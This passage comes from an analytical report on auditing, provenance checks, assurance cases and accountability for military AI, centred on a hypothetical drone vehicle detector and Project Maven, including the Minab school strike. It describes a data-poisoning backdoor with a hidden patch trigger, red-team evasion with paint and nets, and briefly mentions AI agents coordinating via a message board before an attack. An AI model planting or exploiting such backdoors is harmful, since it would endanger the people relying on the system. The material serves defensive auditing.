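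For models too large to rebuild, an auditor can rerun a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints and compare the hashes, much as anyone can replay single steps of OPEN-1B. If there are N intervals, the builder cheated in k of them and the auditor reruns m, the chance of missing all the cheating is roughly

(1 − m/N)ᵏ

Rerunning 50 of 1,000 training intervals takes about 5 percent of the original computation. The chance of catching at least one false interval is 5 percent if there is only one, about 40 percent if there are ten, and more than 99 percent if there are a hundred. The builder must hand over the hashes before learning which intervals the auditor will choose. A dishonest builder needs only one false interval to insert different weights, so the auditor should also rerun any interval in which the weights changed unusually fast. Rerunning intervals, like a full rebuild, requires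 repeatable arithmetic and access to the data.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check where a model came from without rerunning its training. Some processors contain a private key installed by the manufacturer. When the computer starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old answer. If the training program also hashes its data and the finished weights, the signed statement can link the software, the data and the weights.

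With attestation, the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead of the builder. Researchers with physical access have broken several such protections, which is a serious weakness for a drone that may crash in enemy territory. Attestation is more useful in a guarded data centre. Even there, somebody still has to inspect the images, because attestation can show only that the declared program ran on the declared images.

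### The Accelerated Mission Software instruction

Some of these records are now mandatory for the US military. The Department of Defense's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires an accurate SBOM for all software the Department develops, buys or operates. The Department's organisations must create SBOMs for custom software and obtain them for commercial products. The SBOMs must include open-source and other third-party components, and everything those components depend on.

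The instruction also requires an automated build process that produces a verifiable history of the software and protects it from tampering. Officials must consider whether a third-party component offers signatures and reproducible builds, but may accept one that doesn't. The rules exclude software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and organisations can apply for exceptions. The Department's chief information officer still has to define and maintain the formats for the evidence, which will determine how much an outsider can check.

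Suppliers may not put up much resistance to providing SBOMs. DoW CIO's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, which covers companies' answers to a Department request for information, reports that the companies were overwhelmingly willing to do so. They differed over whether they or a third party should do the reporting.

For AI, the instruction requires projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". A contractor that uses a language model to write the detector's map-conversion code must record which one. The images used to test the detector probably count too. It is much less clear whether the rule covers the images used to train the detector, because those images produced weights and the rule appears in a part about using AI to develop software.

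The instruction's definition of software doesn't mention weights or training data, so a contractor could supply a complete list of code libraries and leave out the origin of the labels. A broader reading is possible, because the stated purpose of the AI record includes tracing "AI-driven components" and the general rules on build history apply to all covered software. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act, which deals with AI security, may eventually cover some of what the definition omits. Until then, a buyer should write the missing items into the contract: the hash of the base weights, the source of every image and label, and signed records of fine-tuning and conversion.

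## Auditing and the case for trusting a system

Even if a contractor supplies every hash and signed record the contract requires, the army may still not know whether to rely on the detector. The records must also be true and support the contractor's claims. In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks both against stated criteria.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would do both verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as that the contractor trained the detector on 5,000 images from named sources, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing something, such as how many trucks the detector finds in fog. They would examine the whole organisation as well as the model, since a good detector can still do harm if its maker lets outsiders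 copy the weights. The proposal has not been fully tried, and several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing.

Auditors often use tests, but they can't tell from a test result how many failed versions came before it. They may also use a red team, a group with permission to try to make the system fail, for example by painting trucks until the detector misses them. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, because the team may only have lacked time or imagination.

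Certification is a recognised body's decision, which may be based on an audit, that a system or organisation met a standard on a certain date. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from computer security, argues that no general certificate of "secure enough" is possible, because security requirements depend on the use and the threat. An incident investigation starts from a known event and works backwards, as the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face did.

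### What each level of access can support

Suppose somebody poisoned 50 of the detector's 5,000 training images so that the detector ignores any tank with a patch of 20 black and white squares in a particular pattern.

An auditor who can only send images and read the answers has to guess the pattern. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to colour 20 squares, so 10,000 different guesses have less than a 1 percent chance of including the right one. A backdoor may respond to near matches too, which improves the odds, but the auditor would first have to suspect a patch of this kind. Queries can support a claim about how often the detector succeeds in conditions like those of the test, but they can't rule out hidden behaviour.

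An auditor who has the detector's weights can calculate which small patterns make it miss tanks, run white-box attacks, and compare the weights' hashes with those on the drone. But the auditor can't tell from the weights alone where they came from, or whether the developers tested the detector on images they had also used for training.

An auditor with the training images and labels has a much easier job. One image in a hundred shows a tank with no box, so a random sample of 300, which one person can check in a day, has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor would then have to find out whether the missing boxes were sabotage or carelessness.

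Documents, logs and interviews can also support claims about how the builders behaved, such as whether they ignored a warning. For example, auditors could not have learned by querying OpenAI's models that one of its teams knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Since records can be false and staff can forget, auditors should check one kind of evidence against another, for instance by replaying a few logged decisions with the stored weights.

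Outside testers can find real problems without full access to a system. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety issues before models were released, and that developers then fixed them. But a company may use its riskiest model only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. An auditor who queries only the public product examines neither of these, and a military customer could well be using the version with fewer safeguards.

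Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so an army that suspects the supplier of a large language model of lying cannot yet buy an audit that would show whether it is. A small detector is easier to check, because the army can rebuild it from the declared images.

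### An assurance case for the vehicle detector

An assurance case explains why the evidence justifies a particular use of a system. It starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that must all hold, and attaches evidence to each. It should also state its assumptions and what observation would prove it wrong.

The top claim for the detector might be that it is good enough to tell an operator which vehicles to examine, provided the flight is in daylight, over farmland and at a height of 100 to 300 metres. The test results below are invented.

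| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It marks at least 90 percent of military trucks and at most 1 percent of civilian vehicles | It missed 28 of 400 trucks and marked 5 of 1,200 civilian vehicles | The vehicles are an independent, representative sample | Field checks that find recall clearly below 90 percent |
| The drone runs the version that the testers used | Hashes of the weights, code and settings match the test record at every start | Nobody has altered the program that checks the hashes | One mismatch |
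| The enemy cannot cheaply hide a truck | A red team with the weights tried nets, mud and paint for a month without success | The enemy has no better methods | One cheap pattern that works from several angles |
| Flights stay within the tested conditions | The software warned the operator every time a test flight broke a limit | The limits cover the conditions that matter | A flight in thick haze without a warning |
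| Operators reject most false alerts | A trial with 20 operators and realistic footage | Operators in the field are no more hurried or tired | Logs in which operators accept nearly every alert |

If the vehicles are independent, both results in the first row meet the requirement with 95 percent confidence. But the top claim requires the sub-claims in all five rows to be true. If each sub-claim has a 95 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77 percent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent, depending on how much their failures overlap.

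The case also has to state what it does not cover, which here is flights at night or in snow and any use without an operator. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* calls such statements "negative guarantees" and argues that AI researchers have given them less attention than security engineers have. An officer who wants to use the detector at night should see immediately that nobody has shown it to be safe for that.

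The contractor's engineers know the detector best, but they also want the case to succeed. Someone else should therefore fill in the last column and then look for those observations.

### When the tested version is not the one in use

Most of the other evidence depends on the second row of the table. Suppose the contractor retrains the detector on snow pictures a week before delivery, and the hashes no longer match. The test on 400 trucks, the red team's month of work and the trial with operators then all concern the old detector, so nobody has evidence that the new one is better, though it may be. Only the evidence about flight limits still applies, because ordinary code produces those warnings.

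The record of the tested version must include the settings, the image-processing code and the camera's firmware as well as the weights. For example, if somebody raises the score threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, the weights keep the same hash, but the drone stops reporting trucks that score 0.65.

A mismatch between the analysed and fielded versions of an automatic flight-control system played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The original safety analysis assumed that the system could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the analysis it had sent to the US aviation regulator still gave the old figure.

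Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to their findings, so that a finding lapses automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management at regular intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts. For the detector, a failed hash check at start-up could trigger withdrawal of the approval and display the reason to the operator.

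### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access may still reach the conclusion the client wants. If the contractor pays, an auditor who fails the detector may lose next year's work. The army could pay instead, or suppliers could contribute to a common fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period before people move between a company and a firm that audits it.

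A contractor who chooses the auditor can secretly commission several audits and show the army only a pass. If a poor detector has a 20 percent chance of passing any one audit, it has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent audits. The army can prevent this selective reporting by choosing the auditor itself or by requiring the contractor to register every audit before it begins.

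The right to publish matters just as much, because if the contractor can suppress a bad report, the army can't conclude anything from the absence of one. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* notes that companies that hire outside security auditors often promise in advance to release the report. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full text.

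Liability is harder to get right. Auditors who face no penalty for careless work risk little besides their reputation, but if they are liable for every fault they miss, they may refuse the job or fill the report with qualifications. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow established good practice.

An army's own testers do not depend on the contractor for money, but they may answer to a commander who wants the detector in service by spring.

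### How much to keep secret

Publishing everything an auditor learned about a military detector would help the enemy, but secrecy has a poor record as a system's main defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* traces the modern preference for openness to this principle. It accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who would have found the faults, which exist even if nobody publishes them.

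With a well-designed cipher, only the key has to stay secret, and users can change the key quickly. A detector's weights are a poor substitute for a key, because the enemy may recover them from any crashed drone and the army may need weeks to retrain the model. The retrained detector may also share many of the old one's weaknesses. Testers should therefore follow Kerckhoffs and assume that the enemy has the weights.

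The case for publishing known weaknesses, however, is less convincing for a detector than for ordinary software. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, so that the maker has time to fix it. But retraining may not fix a detector's weakness to a certain paint pattern, and then publishing it would show the enemy which pattern to use. Openness also helps only if competent people examine the system and its owner acts on what they find, a caveat the paper credits to the security expert Bruce Schneier.

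The best compromise is to give different people different amounts of information. Cleared auditors should see everything, and units that use the detector should know where it fails. The public can learn who did the audit, how they did it, what they could not examine and whether the detector passed. Outsiders still couldn't check the findings themselves, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

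### Audits as paperwork

Critics fear that audits turn into paperwork that protects the audited company instead of the people who rely on it. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but Enron collapsed the following year after it emerged that the accounts had hidden large debts.

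An assurance case can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that those responsible had treated it as paperwork. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The review found that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

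An audit can also give a developer legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces successive versions of a California bill on bodies that assess AI systems. Under an early version, if one of these bodies had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The official summary of the enacted law contains no such presumption.

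Defenders of audits can reply that these cases call for better auditing, since without an audit the public would have only the company's word. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such oversight addresses the problem at Enron better than the one with the Nimrod, where the people involved needed to be more curious as well as have fewer conflicts of interest.

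An army can also test its auditors by hiding ten known faults in the detector's records, such as a mislabelled tank or a wrong version number, and counting how many the auditor reports. Finding six would suggest that the auditor catches about 60 percent of such faults, although with only ten faults the true rate could be from 26 to 88 percent. An auditor who finds none is probably checking only that the forms are complete.

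### The audit rules of 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier models. The audit requirement in SB 315 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, the developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor's report must explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to state officials. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue for any developer covered.

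OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addressed who could carry out the audits but not TechNet's objection about standards. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which are still immature for frontier models.

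The law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) regulates AI auditors in California but does not require any developer to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company has the controls that its AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not assess their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final text does not. Audit reports must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. The law does not treat a reasonable fee from the company as a conflict of interest.

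President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company commits to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring work. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single test method. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir, a major supplier of military software, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

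None of these measures would give the army an audit of its vehicle detector. A small detector needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ operations for each training image, so training it on 5,000 images 300 times each takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of the Illinois threshold. The company behind the headquarters agent's language model may well be large enough for SB 315 to apply, but that audit would examine the company's plans for catastrophic risks, not whether the agent summarises drone logs correctly. The law defines catastrophic risks as specific kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

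California's registration rule covers only audits tied to state law, so it would not apply to an audit of whether a contractor had met the terms of a federal defence contract. A signatory of the White House accord could satisfy the accord's auditor clause by having an auditor check its own controls, without showing anyone how a military customer uses its model.

An army that wants an audit therefore has to ask for one when it buys the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, with particularly strong requirements for defence and health. The army could reserve the right in the detector's contract to choose the auditor and to give that person the training images, the logs and access to the contractor's staff.

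## Why accountable military use depends on this evidence

An auditor can tell an army what is wrong with its detector, but someone must still be accountable for how the army uses the detector. Accountability means that an identifiable person has a duty to explain what happened, justify it and bear the consequences.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability, because it depends on whether somebody broke a particular rule. A commander may lose his post over a mistake that broke no law, and a government may pay compensation without anyone explaining the mistake. Having a human approve each strike isn't the same as accountability either. An officer who accepts a box labelled "tank, 0.83" has approved a target, but if he doesn't know how often such boxes are wrong, he can justify his decision only by repeating what was on the screen.

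### The argument

The case for linking accountability to tests, records and security has four premises:

1. A commander answers for the effects of an attack that he could reasonably have foreseen.
2. When a learned system helps choose the target, foresight depends on tests that are valid for the version in use and the conditions it meets.
3. After something goes wrong, investigators can work out who should have foreseen it only if they can recover the version, its inputs and its outputs.
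4. An enemy will try to make the tests misleading and the records unreliable.

If these are all true, an army can't properly hold its commanders to account for using such a system unless it has valid tests, recoverable records and security for both.

The first premise has to include what a commander would have foreseen if he had made reasonable enquiries. Otherwise he could best protect himself from blame by learning nothing about his equipment.

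A commander can predict what an artillery shell will do from physics and long experience, but predicting what a detector will do requires testing the current version in the conditions it will meet. The commander therefore needs separate results for each condition, regression tests after every change, and a hash check to confirm that the drone carries the tested version. A unit that has used the detector for a year also learns where it fails, but only if somebody checks the alerts against what was there, which is itself a kind of test.

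The third premise doesn't hold in every case. If a commander ordered his staff to strike everything the detector marked, investigators wouldn't need the model's weights to see what he did wrong. They need the stored weights, the decision log and the provenance records when the dispute is about what the system showed and whether anyone had reason to distrust it.

Enemies can paint vehicles to fool a model, poison its training data or tamper with its weights, so the tests have to include deliberate attacks. The records also need protection from people inside the army, who have a motive to change them if they fear blame. Signing the records helps, and so does keeping a copy of the log on a machine that the unit can't alter.

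The argument makes evidence a necessary condition of accountability and nothing more. An army can have perfect records and still refuse to question anybody.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies the same reasoning before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomy in weapons.

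A lawyer who reviews the vehicle detector has to decide whether forces that rely on it in an attack could distinguish soldiers from civilians. That depends on error rates. When targets are rare, even a detector with few false alarms can be wrong in about half its alerts, so the lawyer has to consider what other checks are made between an alert and a strike. The lawyer also needs to know the conditions in which the detector was tested, so that the approval can exclude all others. Finally, the lawyer needs the results of attempts to fool the detector, since an enemy might be able to make a school bus look like a troop carrier.

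Article 36 doesn't specify when an updated model becomes a new weapon. Reviewing the system after every retraining would be impractical, but a single review would soon be out of date because the model's weights would change. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever regression tests show that the detector performs clearly worse in any important condition, or when the army wants to use it for something new. Lawyers can then reopen an approval if field logs give them reason to.

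Software that recommends targets might never be reviewed if a state classes it as an office tool. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme. In the book, General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agrees wholeheartedly that Maven is a weapons system. The words "means or method of warfare" seem broad enough to cover Maven, but each state decides for itself what to review.

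### One mistaken strike, investigated twice

Suppose that at dusk the detector marks a tractor as a tank, an officer approves a strike, and three farm workers die.

In the first version of the story, the drone kept only compressed video, and the contractor has since replaced the detector's weights. Investigators run the video through the current detector, which gives the tractor a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.60. The old weights may have been worse, compression may have changed the picture, or there may never have been a box and the officer made the mistake himself. He remembers a box with a high score, but he can't prove it. The contractor says that the detector passed its tests, and the commander says that an officer approved the strike. Both statements may be true. The inquiry will probably blame either nobody or the officer, because he acted last.

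In the second version, the log holds the frame, the hash of the weights, the box and its score of 0.83. It also records that the officer accepted the alert four seconds after it appeared. Investigators load the stored weights, run the frame and get 0.83 again, so the detector did raise the alert. But the hash doesn't match the one in the test report, because the contractor had added snow pictures and retrained the model a week earlier. The version that passed the tests gives the same tractor a score of 0.35.

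The investigators then run both versions on 400 pictures of tractors at dusk. The tested version marks 4 as tanks and the new one marks 60. They use the build record to trace the new training pictures to a labelling firm that had labelled 200 tractors as tanks. They also find that the start-up check warned of the mismatched hash, and that a technician overrode the warning on the commander's written order.

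The contractor now has to explain why it delivered a retrained model without a regression test, and the commander has to explain why he flew it despite the warning. The commander may have a good answer, for instance that his troops were under fire and he had no other drone. The officer has to explain the four seconds, though he may have been watching the vehicle for ten minutes before the box appeared.

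Even with all these records, the investigators can't tell from the labels whether the firm was careless or hostile, and they can't know whether the officer would have recognised the tractor if he had looked longer. Nor can the records settle how much blame each person deserves, which is a moral and legal judgement.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The running example is close to current practice. Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir built for Project Maven, combines many sources of intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models label possible targets in drone or satellite feeds and put a yellow box around them. Users can check the labels, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

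In the most widely repeated test result, Maven is right 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. War on the Rocks describes these as 2024 figures for identifying "objects" in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. York's (2024) Kyiv Independent article, *NYT*, attributes a narrower claim to Bloomberg, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, or 30 percent in snow. People often leave out the snow figure when they repeat the other two, though it would matter most to a commander planning a winter operation.

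Neither account gives the number of images, the rate of false alarms or the version of the model. If the test used 100 independent pictures of tanks, Maven's true rate of recognising them could be between about 50 and 70 percent. Developers have had two years since the test to improve it, and War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed.

How well people and Maven do together also depends on how they divide the work, which these figures don't measure. If both figures measure the share of tanks found, and the two make their mistakes independently, the pair will find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent, of the tanks when analysts look only at what Maven marks. When both search every image and either can raise an alert, they will find 1 − 0.40 × 0.16, or about 94 percent. The second arrangement saves no labour and produces more false alarms, so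 a hurried headquarters is likely to move towards the first.

Reports from early use are mixed. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later got some value from the algorithms with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

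*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps and software companies improved Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, and developers could respond quickly when users reported a fault. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, the developers worked with them to improve it across different conditions. Field trials should work this way, but the published account gives no performance figures from before or after the repair. Soldiers in combat could also miss a similar decline if they can't check the algorithm's results against what was really there.

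### Operation Epic Fury

The US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used Maven on a much larger scale. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, saying the system supported strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days", an average of 342 a day. This is consistent with a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

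Some accounts also give a figure of 5,000 targets a day. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson uses this figure for how many targets the system could process daily after language models were added, up from about 1,000 before. The campaign's actual average was far lower.

All these numbers measure speed or volume. The Department of Defense and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Stanley said that his office tests its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense reports no test results. The public doesn't know how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how often the proposals or rejections were wrong.

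The best-documented error came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The military has not published its inquiry, but Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays what officials familiar with it told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football field and painted play areas. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database.

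Planners processed the site through Maven, which recommended it for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected the software to notice old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school, as The New Indian Express stresses in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

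Minab is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Maven's models, since software that correctly passed on a false record could have produced the same recommendation. It does support the need for a written requirement. Users relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform, and testing whether it could detect outdated records would have exposed the misunderstanding before the war. The case also supports the claim about recoverable records, since investigators could find where the warning was lost because they had the databases, images, targeting records and computer logs.

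In this case, a finding of possible liability has not led to public accountability. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, though the mission's report is not binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no commander has publicly explained the decision.

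### "Soldiers are not reproducible either"

Demanding more from a machine than from a person looks like a double standard, especially if the machine makes fewer mistakes. On the 2024 figures, human analysts got about one tank in six wrong. Nobody can rerun a soldier's reasoning, yet armies held commanders accountable long before file hashing existed.

One reply is that a hundred drones with the same weights can all miss the same tank, while a hundred analysts will tend to make different mistakes. A faulty model therefore does more damage than a faulty analyst before anybody notices. Investigators can also ask a soldier what he saw and what he had learned in training, but they can't question a vehicle detector, so they have to rerun it.

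This reply doesn't justify bit-for-bit repeatability, which most inquiries don't need. People's accounts of their own decisions are also often unreliable, so replaying a detector may provide better evidence. People who share a source can all make the same mistake, as the staff who relied on the database entry for Minab did. The objection is right that armies should also keep better records of human decisions.

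### "A human approves every strike"

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Supporters of this view argue that a trained officer brings context and legal judgement that no model has. They say that an officer who is responsible for the decision can reject bad advice, and that it hardly matters how the model produced it.

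Experiments on automated advice count against this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to point out, while people without an aid missed about 3 percent. Expertise helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

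Neither experiment involved soldiers, but Manson's interviews suggest a similar risk. Kraus quotes an officer who described accepting the algorithm's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." It's unclear from the quotation how many of those detections were wrong, and quick acceptance is reasonable if a tool has proved reliable.

Approvers may also have little time. Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Staff may have prepared many targets long before, so a quick approval isn't necessarily careless. But an approver who can check only the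 screen can't catch an error in the data behind it.

Human approval still has value because it identifies who made the decision, and because an alert person with a second source of information will stop some mistakes. An army can measure how many by inserting known false alerts into exercises and counting the rejections. If officers reject 80 percent of them, approval is a safeguard with a known failure rate, but that rate applies only to the workload and the kinds of error in the exercise.

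### "Secrecy prevents any real check"

One argument against collecting this evidence is that the public will never see it, so it does nothing for accountability. An army can't publish its detector's error rates without showing the enemy where to hide, and complete logs would be valuable to spies. Project Maven is a good example of this secrecy. Kraus notes that its budget is classified and that it has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years.

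But people with security clearances can examine secret evidence, and commanders can answer to courts martial, inspectors or a committee of the legislature. The Minab investigators worked with classified records and apparently reached definite conclusions, although President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened there.

Accountability conducted in secret works only if somebody outside the chain of command can insist on it. Engineers can make sure that evidence exists and that nobody has altered it, but they can't make a government disclose it. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, according to officials, the investigation had been all but complete for several months, while the Department of Defense maintained that it was still going on. A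 House defence bill would require the final report to reach a committee within 30 days of completion. As described, the clause lets the Department decide when the report is complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would remove that discretion, though it might force investigators to report before they had finished.

### "Delay costs lives too"

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it, and one member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Nobody can test that claim, but the general concern is serious, because if a new system would prevent such mistakes, people die while it is still being tested.

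Imagine a force that makes 300 targeting decisions a day, six of them wrong. A new system will either cut the errors to three a day or raise them to nine, and a 30-day test would reveal which. Without the test, say that nobody would notice for a year. Let p be the chance that the system is an improvement. The expected number of errors avoided in the year is then

fielding at once: 3 × 365 × (2p − 1)

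testing first: 3 × 335 × p

If the army is 70% confident in the system (p = 0.7), fielding it at once avoids 438 errors, while testing it first avoids about 704. Testing first avoids more errors unless p is above 0.92, and the army could hardly be that confident without earlier tests. War on the Rocks adds that troops bypass tools they don't trust, so skipping a test may not speed up real use. It criticises NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, for requiring the deployment of new models within a month.

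This reply is weaker for a short war. In a 38-day campaign, a 30-day test would leave only eight days of benefit, and the break-even point would fall to p = 0.56. An army already at war may be right to use a promising system after a few days of trials, particularly for defence against incoming missiles. It should still keep the logs, which takes almost no time.

This makes testing before a war even more important. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Department of Defense, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a response to an attack, especially when a government has chosen to start the operation. The school in Minab was on a pre-planned list, and the false entry had been in the database for years.

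## What defence rules require of machine-learning systems

An army is more likely to test its detector before a war if a rule requires it. In the United States, Congress, the president and the Department of Defense have all written rules about military AI. Some are binding on the people who build and buy a system, while others are only advice. The rules also differ in what they require. A team with a poor detector can easily comply with a rule that every project must have a test plan, but not with a rule that the detector must find 90 percent of military trucks in an independent test.

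### Permission to run on a military network

Before a system runs on a Department of Defense network, an official must formally accept its security risk by signing an authorization to operate. Under the Risk Management Framework, the Department's long-standing procedure, the system's team first rates how much harm it would do if outsiders read the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. The team then picks security controls, such as limits on who can log in, from a standard catalogue. Assessors check the controls before the official decides whether to sign.

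The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this procedure to AI. Its tables list the threats in each phase of a system's life and match them with controls from CNSSI 1253, the catalogue for national security systems. Many of the threats come from MITRE's ATLAS. The recommended controls include an integrity check on software and models, which would detect altered weights.

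If the vehicle detector runs on a server at a ground station, the server needs its own authorization. The detector goes through a shorter assessment, and the team adds the assessment results, a software bill of materials and the detector's test results to the server's file. If the team can't fix a serious security flaw before deployment, the official can refuse to authorize the system, or approve it with a written plan that records the remaining risk.

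The guide is advisory, so the Department's organisations can decide which controls are suitable and feasible, although they still need an authorization. It sets no performance standard and refers readers to a separate toolkit on responsible AI. An official who learns from the file that the detector misses most tanks in snow can consider this when deciding whether to authorize the system, but the guide gives no figure below which he should refuse. A signed authorization is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody examined the server's security, but weak evidence that the detector works.

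### Continuous authorization and the wait for a signature

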